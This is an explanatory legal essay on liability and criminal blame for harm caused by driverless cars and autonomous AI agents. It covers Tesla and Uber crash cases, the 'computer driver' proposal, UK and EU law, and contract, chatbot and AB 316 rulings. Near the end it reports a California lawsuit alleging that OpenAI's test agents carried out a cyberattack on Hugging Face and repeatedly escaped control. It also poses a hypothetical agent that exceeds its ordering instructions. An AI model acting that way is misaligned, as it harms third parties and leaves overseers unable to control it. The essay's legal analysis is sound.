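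Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) identifies two main theories of defect: Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and it did too little to keep them attentive. The plaintiffs did not have to prove that the software should have recognized the stop sign. Neither theory would help the cyclist, because the robotaxi had no driver to keep attentive and was probably on a road its maker had approved.

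Even in a case this large, the plaintiffs had trouble getting evidence. Tesla told them that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it, and the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Stempel, 2026), and Tesla appealed. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. Applying that limit to Tesla's share of the compensatory award would cut the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million. A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard (*Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). The Chamber's case page lists the appeal as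 pending.

Plaintiffs have also lost such cases. In 2023 Tesla won the first US trial over a death blamed on Autopilot, the second time that year that a jury declined to find its software defective, according to Carrier Management (2023). Others end in private settlements. In 2023 a Tesla using Full Self-Driving, which like Autopilot needs a human to supervise it, killed Johna Story, 71, as she helped direct traffic around an earlier crash on an Arizona highway. Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports a settlement on undisclosed terms.

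### Settlements with nobody driving

The best-known payment to someone injured by a car with nobody at the wheel is still Cruise's settlement with the pedestrian its robotaxi dragged, which Fortune (2024) put at $8 million to $12 million. There appears to be no reported US jury verdict for a serious injury caused by such a car.

The Cruise crash would have been difficult to try because a human driver hit the pedestrian first, and a jury would have had to decide which injuries the robotaxi added. In Center for Auto Safety's *Part 1 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*, Widen says that Cruise had taken the position that its vehicles owed other road users a duty of care. He argues that Cruise would therefore be liable for making her injuries worse if a human driver would be liable for doing the same. Other companies don't have to concede that duty, and Widen and Koopman want a statute that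 would make the concession unnecessary.

### The computer driver proposal

Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, propose that legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver." A victim could then bring an ordinary negligence claim against the manufacturer for its automation's negligent driving. The software would count as a driver only for deciding whether the driving was careless. It would not become a legal person, and the manufacturer would pay any damages.

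According to *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2023), the test is whether the software took at least the care expected of an attentive and unimpaired human in similar circumstances. *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) calls failing this test "synthetic negligence" and stresses that the comparison is with a reasonable driver, not an average one, because the average includes people who are drunk or texting.

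The cyclist's case would be much like one against a taxi driver. She would show that the light was red, that the car went through it and that the collision broke her leg. Because a careful human would have stopped, the manufacturer would pay, and she wouldn't need to explain why the software failed. The manufacturer could still argue that she was partly to blame, for instance because she had no lights at night. If so, the usual state rules on shared fault would reduce her damages or, in a few states, bar her claim.

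The proposal also covers cars that hand control back to a person. For a specified part of the takeover period, the human could not be found contributorily negligent under the proposed law. Widen and Koopman want to avoid what they call a "moral crumple zone," in which a human absorbs the blame for a crash that the technology began. When a human is supposed to supervise the software throughout, the relevant questions under their rules are whether the car monitored the driver effectively and whether the driver should reasonably have known to step in.

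They would leave the current division between federal and state power in place. In his 2023 *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, Koopman nevertheless asked Congress for a law stating that the manufacturer owes other road users a duty of care, with each state applying its own liability law. No legislature had adopted a "reasonable computer driver" standard when Greenberg Traurig surveyed the field in May 2026.

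### Why they think defect claims suit ordinary crashes badly

Their main reason is cost. Koopman and Widen call negligence the more efficient way to settle "garden-variety" accidents in which the software clearly drove badly. Car crashes produce more personal injury suits in the United States than any other kind of accident, and courts can handle them because most involve simple questions about who did what. If every collision with a robotaxi required an inquiry into software design, small claims would not be worth bringing. If the cyclist lost $80,000 and her experts charged $100,000, no lawyer working for a share of the award would take the case. The Benavides plaintiffs could justify the expense, but they waited more than six years from the crash to the verdict.

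A defect claim also concerns the design of a whole fleet, while the cyclist's complaint is about one car at one junction, so the company can argue that its software prevents far more injuries than it causes. Koopman and Widen reply that tort and criminal law do not work that way for people. Someone who has saved a thousand lives is not excused for a homicide, and a driver with a perfect forty-year record is still at fault for running a red light while drunk.

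The contrast with product law on this point may be smaller than suggested, because a good overall safety record seems likely to be considered where the legal test weighs a design's risks against its benefits. However, FreightWaves' *Autonomous trucking faces growing product liability risks* quotes a lawyer named Gober, who says that jurors in a defect case will not be asked whether the vehicle was safer than a human driver.

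### Is a careful human the right comparison?

Some critics want machines to meet a higher standard. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* notes that human driving killed more than 40,000 Americans in 2023, and calls for automated systems to be ten times safer than humans overall and at least as safe in every condition where they operate. Part of the answer is that attentive, unimpaired drivers, the proposal's benchmark, did not cause most of those deaths. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes how demanding Koopman's comparison is. After a robotaxi crash in Santa Monica during a chaotic school drop-off, he would ask whether the car was cautious enough for its surroundings as well as how quickly it reacted.

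Koopman and Widen also treat the human standard as a minimum. They argue that even a manufacturer that is never negligent should have a better safety record than human drivers under comparable conditions, follow industry safety standards and avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people. They count crashes for which the software was not legally to blame, such as those caused by a fleet braking so oddly that other cars keep running into it.

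Even as a minimum, the standard of an attentive human driver affects who gets paid. Suppose a child runs out from behind a van, where no human could have seen her in time. A robotaxi's radar detects her, but its software brakes late and the car hits her. An attentive human would also have hit her, so her family's negligence claim would probably fail. The proposal would still let the family claim that the car was defective, but they would have to pay the full cost of proving it.

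The objection that software makes mistakes no human would make does not rule out comparing it with an attentive human driver, because the standard looks at the driving and not at the reason for it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that followed the front half of a long articulated bus, ignored the back half and drove into it. Other robotaxis have dragged downed power lines along a street and driven into wet concrete. The paper acknowledges that human drivers can and do make all of these types of mistakes. An attentive person doesn't drive into a bus that is plainly in front of them, so a robotaxi that does so falls short of the standard, whatever caused the error.

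Comparing the car to a human driver works less well for harms that no single driver could cause. When a network failure strands dozens of cars and an ambulance arrives late, each car may have simply stopped, as a confused but careful motorist would. The comparison is also awkward for choices made in advance. Emmons (2020) observes in *Reasonable Robot Standard* that we judge a human's split-second decision in light of the circumstances, whereas engineers write a car's response beforehand. Koopman and Widen expect such no-win crashes to be rare. For now, they suggest that once harm is likely, the software may try to reduce it but may not steer into anyone who was not already in danger.

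Ordinary product liability law may be enough to compensate people injured by driverless cars. Brookings' *Products Liability and Driverless Cars* notes that the idea of letting a computer control a vehicle's systems for safety predates driverless cars. Greenberg Traurig reports that courts increasingly treat the automated driving system as a product like brakes or airbags, and that some rulings have imposed strict liability. A German government ethics commission concluded in 2017 that product liability should govern harm done by computer drivers. Koopman and Widen would keep product liability claims available, but Koopman told Congress they should be "a last resort" for a victim of a red-light crash.

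The Benavides verdict supports the critics for deaths and grave injuries, since the plaintiffs won under existing law, but it is weak evidence about an $80,000 claim. A robotaxi company may well pay the cyclist anyway, because fighting over an obvious red-light violation would expose its engineering files. That would make the gap in the law smaller in practice, but she would still be negotiating without the simple claim she would have against a human driver.

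### Britain: the insurer pays first

Britain settled much of this question in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, before it had any driverless cars to insure. Under the Act, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is liable to the people injured. They do not have to prove that anyone was careless or that anything was defective. In an ordinary British crash, they would have to prove that the driver was negligent (Glassbrook, Northey and Milligan, *A Practical Guide to the Law of Driverless Cars*, 2019).

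Once the insurer has settled with the injured person, it can claim the money back from whoever was responsible for the accident, such as the software's maker. The difficult lawsuit still happens, but between parties who can afford it. An insurer with fifty similar claims can hire one set of experts for all of them. It can also raise the premium or refuse to renew the policy if the car's record is poor.

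The Act has limits and exceptions:

- The insurer can reduce the payment if the injured person was partly to blame.
- It owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if the accident was wholly due to that person's negligence in letting the car drive itself when this was not appropriate.
- The policy may exclude or limit cover for an insured person who made prohibited software changes, or who failed to install updates they should have known were critical to safety. The insurer must still pay an injured outsider like the cyclist, and may then recover from the insured person.

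An injured cyclist still has to show that the automated vehicle caused the accident, and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 doesn't say what counts as causing it when several road users contributed. Courts have had little chance to decide, because the Act's compensation rule covers only vehicles that the government has formally recognized as able to drive themselves, and it had recognized none when Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024.

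### The European Union: software as a product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 law, keeps the defect claim and makes it easier to win. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A robotaxi already on the road by then stays under the old rules, although a software update that substantially modifies it can count as putting a new product on the market.

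The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so defendants cannot argue that the cyclist was hurt by a service or by mere information. She can sue both the maker of the car and the maker of a defective component, such as the driving software. Liability is strict, so she does not have to prove that either was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after its release. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

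The rules on evidence would help the injured person most. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if she shows that the car violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use. Running a plainly visible red light might qualify as an obvious malfunction. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect was likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

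A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect did not exist when it released the product. It can't do this if the defect was within its control and came from software, updates or a failure to supply safety updates. It may still argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available, unless the member state has removed that defense.

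The directive does not replace national traffic law. In Germany, the cyclist would still do better to claim from the car's keeper, who is strictly liable, and leave the keeper's insurer to pursue the manufacturer. Avto magazin's *Ko se zaleti avto brez voznika* (2026) notes that European insurers will soon have to handle such claims in practice.

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help victims who sue for carelessness instead. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission said in February 2025 that it foresaw no agreement on the proposal, and formally withdrew it later that year. A cyclist who wants to sue a fleet company that neither made the car nor wrote its software must therefore rely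 on national law, which differs between member states.

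## Can anyone be punished when no human was in control?

An insurer can pay an injured cyclist even if no one is to blame, but punishment normally depends on blame. A serious offense such as manslaughter usually requires both a guilty act and a guilty state of mind. If the empty robotaxi had killed the cyclist, no human would have been driving, and the engineers might all have worked carefully. The law does not regard the software as capable of a guilty act or a guilty state of mind.

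*‘Hard AI Crime’* (2024), a paper on criminal law theory, argues that some advanced AI agents could plausibly have both. It identifies a deeper obstacle in the principle of culpability. On one view, only blameworthiness justifies punishment. On a milder view, punishment may also serve to deter, but it must never exceed what the offender deserves. Both views require an offender capable of moral responsibility. A program that misreads a traffic light does not seem blameworthy in this sense, and punishing it would mean changing it or switching it off, which a regulator can already order. Prosecutors therefore look for a human or a company to charge.

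### The Tempe crash

On March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The automated driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, so the system left the response to Vasquez.

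The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was running, partly because the two radars could interfere with each other. In simulations of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, that braking alone avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed from the actual 39 miles an hour to under 10 in the other three.

Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show. In a test at the site, a police officer could see a colleague in dark clothing similar to Herzberg's from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or soften the impact.

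The investigators also found that Uber had made inattention more likely. In autumn 2017 the company cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings, although it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the 11 months to February 2018. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and people tend to stop monitoring a system that usually works, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

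The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so another county's attorney, Sheila Polk, reviewed the case. Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons. She sent the case back for a decision on other charges. She also recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen, because the crash video probably did not show the events accurately.

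Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, and she pleaded not guilty, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). On July 28, 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. At the hearing, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023), the prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only." Her lawyer replied that a crash was only a matter of time because Uber had put her in the car without a second employee. The defense also said she had been looking at a work messaging program while the show played on a different phone. Meyer (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its Arizona tests.

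### The moral crumple zone

Widen and Koopman use the term "moral crumple zone" for drivers blamed after a handover. The term comes from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, whose *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) applies it to cases in which people wrongly assign responsibility to a human who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but in a moral crumple zone the nearest human takes the blame and the technology keeps its reputation.

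One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it had too much water. No instrument in the control room directly showed the water level, but early news coverage blamed human error. Another is autopilot certification, which treats an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover still goes wrong, the failure counts as the pilot's.

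Elish does not think this happens in every accident. In the 1980s a computerized radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error that its operators could not see. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones to form when an accident gets immediate publicity and the operator seems to have had a chance to intervene. Both were true in Tempe, where television stations replayed the video of Vasquez looking down and the police chief soon told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault.

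Vasquez only partly fits Elish's theory. She had a working brake pedal and a clear view of the road, so she deserved some of the blame. The stronger complaint is that prosecutors charged only her, even though other people had decided to remove the second operator and run the car without the Volvo's emergency braking. Elish's theory is about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, so it cannot explain why Polk cleared Uber. Crimes by companies are also harder to prove.

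Private drivers can also be prosecuted. In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and killed two people. Prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022. NHPR describes the case as probably the first felony prosecution of someone using a partially automated driving system.

### What prosecutors could charge without a driver

An empty robotaxi has no backup driver to prosecute. Where Britain's 2024 Act requires someone in the driving seat, it gives that person immunity for how the car drives itself. Lawmakers who still want criminal liability have several options, each of which needs different proof.

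The most obvious option is to charge the company with homicide. In US states that follow the Model Penal Code, the prosecutor generally has to show that the board or a senior manager authorized the crime or recklessly tolerated it. Under Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, the prosecutor must instead prove that the way the company managed its activities caused the death and was a gross breach of its duty of care, and that senior management played a substantial part in the breach. A company that kept its self-driving cars in service after weeks of reports that they were running red lights might be guilty under either test, but one that tested thoroughly and missed a rare fault would not be.

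A second option is to punish dishonesty about safety, which is the approach that UK Parliament chose in the 2024 Act. It would be a crime for a self-driving company or a licensed operator to:

- give the government information that is false or misleading in a way that matters to safety
- fail to provide safety information that the rules or an official notice require
- destroy, hide or alter such information in order to keep accurate information from the government.

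The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Information matters to safety if it would change a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. For the first two offenses, the prosecutor does not have to prove intent to deceive, but the company has a defense if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions.

Suppose a robotaxi company tells the government that its cars reliably recognize half-hidden traffic lights, when its own tests show that the cars often miss them. It commits the offense when it gives the false information, before any car has crashed. If a car then runs such a light and kills a cyclist, the company may be guilty of an aggravated offense, which carries a maximum sentence of 14 years. The prosecutor would have to prove that accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of such an incident. The company could avoid conviction for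 the aggravated offense by proving that its original offense no longer had a significant effect on the risk, for instance because it had since repaired the fault.

To prove that a company misled the government, prosecutors would need its internal test results and a copy of what it told the government. They would not need to explain to a jury why the software missed the light. Cruise's criminal fine in the United States was also for a false report. But a company that reports honestly commits none of these offenses, even if its car kills someone.

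Companies cannot go to prison, so the British Act also makes individuals liable. The government may require a company to nominate a person, with that person's consent, to be responsible for the information it provides. If the company commits an information offense, the nominated person is guilty too, unless they can prove that they took all reasonable precautions to prevent it. A senior manager is guilty only if the prosecutor proves that they consented to the offense or connived in it. The nominated person could therefore be convicted over a report they didn't know was false, and a company might be tempted to nominate someone junior. Elish's concern could then apply to an office worker instead of a driver. The offenses were not in force at the end of May 2026.

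Iowa's failed bill was harsher. Its rule on owners appeared under the heading "Civil and criminal liability," and the state would only have had to show that the defendant owned the car and that the ADS was engaged. Liability based on ownership is common for parking tickets, but it would be very hard to justify for a death, because the owner of a properly maintained car may have done nothing wrong.

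Lawmakers could also decide that there is no crime when nobody was dishonest or reckless, and leave the matter to regulators and insurers. Uber's conduct after Tempe gives this option some support. The company kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, restored the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It also changed the software to allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the point of impact. Uber made these changes without being prosecuted, although it was under federal investigation and Arizona had suspended its testing. The drawback is that many people want someone to be punished after a death.

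### Whom people blame

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, tested how far people's wish to punish extends to machines. They asked 3,315 US residents to judge a harmful act in medicine or war. Each participant read about a human, an AI program or a robot, either supervised or fully autonomous. On a scale from 0 to 3, participants rated the punishment deserved at an average of 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. The type of agent accounted for about 16 percent of the variation (a partial eta squared of 0.16). Whether the agent was supervised accounted for about 1 percent.

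Participants wanted to punish the machines even though they doubted it would work. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the chance that punishment would deter a machine at −0.75 and that it would achieve retribution at −0.89. They also opposed letting machines own assets that could be used to pay damages (−0.96). A replication with 244 demographically representative participants supported the findings.

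The study by Lima and colleagues suggests that describing software as the driver draws more blame to the company that made it, even if people are willing to punish the machine. When the machine was fully autonomous, participants blamed its human supervisor less than when it was supervised, but held others connected with it, such as the manufacturer, more responsible.

When a human and a machine share control of a car and both make mistakes, people may blame the machine less than the human. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments, with 786, 382 and 586 participants, who read about crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. The descriptions varied whether a human or a machine was the main driver and which of them was the backup. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it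 was human (53.36) or a machine (49.78). But when the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in, participants in the first two experiments blamed the machine less than the human.

In the second experiment, the machine's average rating for blame and causal responsibility was 75.56 when it drove alone. The rating was 21 percent lower (59.50) when a human was the backup, and 36 percent lower (48.51) when the human was the main driver. These ratings combine blame for the car with blame for the company that made it. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so they were not simply excusing a less capable driver. The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

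The Tempe crash closely matches the case of a machine driver with a human backup, though a prosecutor's decision depends on evidence and law as well as intuitions about blame.

Joo (2024), in *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine*, asked whether people blame a company less when its AI seems to have a mind. An earlier finding pointed in this direction. As Kawai and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, recount, people had blamed a human-like robot for a failed task more than a machine-like one. Joo's three studies give mixed results:

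| Study | Design | Blame on the AI | Blame on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (180 people) | Participants rated the AI's mind and divided 100 percent of the blame | Up 3.8 points for each step on a seven-point scale of perceived mind | Down 3.0 points for each step |
| 2 (163 people) | Some read about an AI with a name, hobbies and a dog; all rated blame freely from 1 to 7 | 3.03, against 2.36 without the description | 6.04, against 5.63 (not significant) |
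| 3 (101 people) | Some read about an AI called Tony who plays guitar; all divided 100 percent of the blame | 10.2 percent, against 5.8 | 23.2 percent, against 29.5 |

The company's share of the blame fell only when participants had to divide 100 percent of the blame, so any blame they added to the AI had to come from someone else. When they could blame everyone as much as they liked, the company's blame rating rose slightly. The effects in the third study were small to moderate (a *d* of about 0.35 in each direction) and significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. In all three studies, participants blamed the company far more than the AI.

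None of these experiments used jurors in a real case or tested the wording of a law such as Texas's, which makes the ADS the operator. A jury that divides fault by percentage, as the Benavides jury did, is closer to Joo's first and third studies than to the second. But that jury could assign a share only to parties the court listed, which would not normally include software that cannot be sued. On this evidence, a company's blame falls more when a person shares control of the car than when the law calls its software the driver.

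## Who answers for AI agents that act online without supervision?

Suppose a bakery owner tells an AI agent to keep the shop stocked with paper cups. The owner rents the agent from a software firm, which built it on a large AI developer's model. One night the agent orders 40,000 cups instead of the usual 4,000, and the wholesaler's sales software accepts the order. Nobody at the bakery or the wholesaler knows about the deal until the cups arrive.

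Contract law has had rules for this kind of deal since the 1990s, and they usually make the bakery pay. The law is less settled when an agent harms someone who never agreed to deal with it, for example by breaking into their computer system. The victim then has to find a company at fault, as the cyclist did, and three or more companies may be candidates.

### Contracts that no human has read

The Uniform Law Commission approved the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) in 1999, and every US state except New York has adopted it. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start or respond to an action without review by an individual. Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human, such as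 a shopper who clicks a button knowing that it will complete a purchase.

Section 14 establishes that a contract exists but doesn't identify the parties to it. To identify them, a court would turn to Section 9, which attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters' comments explain that a person's acts include those of their electronic agent, which the drafters regard as a tool with no will of its own. DeMott's comparison of a program to a typewriter rests on the same idea. The law therefore treats the order as the bakery's, just as if the owner had typed it.

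The drafters had in mind programs that follow preset instructions. They foresaw that software might one day learn from experience and act autonomously, and suggested that courts could then interpret the definition to account for this. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which also covers New York, has a similar rule on electronic agents, but it applies only where the law attributes the agent's action to the person to be bound.

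In July 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that has no legal force until a country enacts it. Like UETA, it prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract merely because no human reviewed it. It is more explicit than UETA about attribution. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose act something was. Otherwise, the act is attributed to the person who uses the automated system for that purpose. In the bakery's case that is the owner, but a software firm that runs agents for thousands of customers might have to argue about which of them was "using" the system.

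### Deals that nobody wanted

UETA gives the bakery little help with the 36,000 extra cups. Section 10 lets an individual cancel a transaction after making a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also report the mistake promptly and not benefit from the goods. This protects a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 but not a business whose own software made the mistake, so the bakery would have to rely on the general law of mistake.

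When just one party to a contract makes a mistake, US law usually lets that party out only if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, seriously affected the bargain, and was not a risk that party bore. In addition, either enforcement must be unconscionable or the other side must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. A wholesaler may have no reason to know of a mistake when a small bakery places a large order, but it would if the bakery ordered four million cups.

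Singapore's highest court decided a more extreme case in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange left few orders on its market, and B2C2's trading program sold ether there for about 250 times the going rate. No human on either side approved the trades. Quoine canceled them when it noticed, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. The court asked what B2C2's programmer had known or believed from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set the extreme price as a safeguard and had not expected anyone to trade at it by mistake, so the majority upheld the contracts.

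The programmer's state of mind is a workable test for a program that follows fixed rules, but it would be much less useful for the bakery's agent, because nobody wrote a rule about 40,000 cups. The UN model law has a test that fits AI agents better, and a court can apply it without examining any code. One party can't rely on an automated system's action if the other party could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew, or should have known, that the other did not expect it. The bakery might satisfy the first half, but it would probably lose on the second unless the wholesaler knew its usual orders. The model law therefore holds the person who chose to use the agent responsible for ordinary surprises, while preventing the other side from exploiting an obvious malfunction.

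### A chatbot is not a separate defendant

The best-known ruling on harm concerns a chatbot that only answered questions. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares for a flight to Toronto after his grandmother's death. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. But it also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow the discount after travel.

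Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission." In February 2024 the tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including C$650.88 in damages.

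In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The ruling does not make companies strictly liable for their chatbots. The tribunal reached its conclusion without examining how the airline had tested the software, and a court hearing a larger claim might want more evidence. The ruling is also a small claims decision from one Canadian province, so it does not bind other courts.

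A Georgia court reached the opposite result in May 2025, in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had given a journalist a false summary of a lawsuit, describing the radio host Mark Walters as accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation and lost. The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors, and that Walters had not shown negligence. The journalist had checked the claim and published nothing. The warnings helped OpenAI because its user had reason to doubt a general-purpose chatbot, whereas Air Canada's customer had no such reason to doubt the airline's own website.

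### A software vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that screened applicants with Workday's software, and he was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not his prospective employer.

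US anti-discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley proceed with his claim that Workday was such an agent, because he alleged that employers had given the company their traditional function of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. She wrote that treating software decision-makers differently from human ones "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era." She rejected his separate theory that Workday was an employment agency.

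The "agent" in *Mobley v. Workday* is the company, not its program, so the ruling fits the view that software can't be an agent under the common law. The ruling gives the injured person a second defendant besides the employer. Each employer may have seen only its own applicants, while Workday could see patterns across all of them.

In May 2025 Judge Lin let the age claim proceed provisionally on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that its customers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. The judge has not decided whether the software discriminated.

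### What California's AB 316 rules out

California dealt with the Air Canada argument by statute. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the alleged harm autonomously. Utah passed a narrower rule in 2024, which prevents companies accused of breaking certain consumer protection laws from arguing in their defense that generative AI made the offending statement.

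AB 316 mainly affects causation. A careless defendant can sometimes escape liability because someone else's unforeseeable act came between the carelessness and the harm. AB 316 prevents a company from arguing that its own software was that other party.

The claimant still has to prove the usual elements of negligence or, in a product case, a defect. The defendant may present evidence about causation and foreseeability and argue that another party was partly to blame. If the bakery's agent had posted a false accusation about a rival, the rival could not win merely by proving that the agent posted it.

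AB 316 bars a company from arguing that its AI acted on its own, but it leaves foreseeability open. A company can therefore make much the same argument by claiming that no careful company would have predicted what the AI did. *Law at the Speed of AI* replies that the legal test is whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not the precise way it happened. Published cases of agents exceeding their instructions therefore make further cases foreseeable, and an agent's unpredictability becomes part of the risk.

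One precedent is *Hughes v. Lord Advocate*, which Britain's highest court decided in 1963. Workers had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy was burned when a lamp fell in and exploded. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, so he won. This is difficult to apply to AI because a court must decide how broadly to define the kind of harm. It is plainly foreseeable by now that an agent with internet access may enter systems it has no permission to enter. But if the harm is defined only as an agent doing something harmful, almost everything becomes foreseeable.

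A California case may soon test the point. On November 16, 2026, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that agents it was testing carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days in July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI has said it is strengthening its safeguards with more isolated test environments and additional monitoring.

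The state relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, so it doesn't need a statute about AI. It wants repayment of money improperly obtained, $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, and court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled, which would make the total far larger. The court orders may matter more than the penalties.

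### Developer, deployer or user

Several companies may have contributed to one agent's conduct, and each can point to the others. What each controls and can foresee is different.

| Party | Controls | Can foresee | Usual effect of contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Training, built-in safeguards, monitoring of models it hosts | General kinds of misbehavior, from its own tests | Caps its liability and makes customers responsible for how they use the model |
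| Deployer of the agent | Tools, permissions, spending limits, points where a human must approve | What could go wrong in the particular job | Accepts some risk from the developer and passes some to users |
| User | The instruction and the accounts the agent may enter | Little beyond the task, unless someone has warned them | Accepts standard terms without negotiating |

In the bakery's case, the software firm could most easily have prevented the mistake by requiring a human to approve any order ten times larger than usual. The developer could not have known what a bakery needs, and the owner may have had no way to set a limit. But the wholesaler's contract is with the bakery, so the bakery pays first and must then try to recover the money from the software firm. Software contracts commonly cap such claims, often at the fees paid over the past year.

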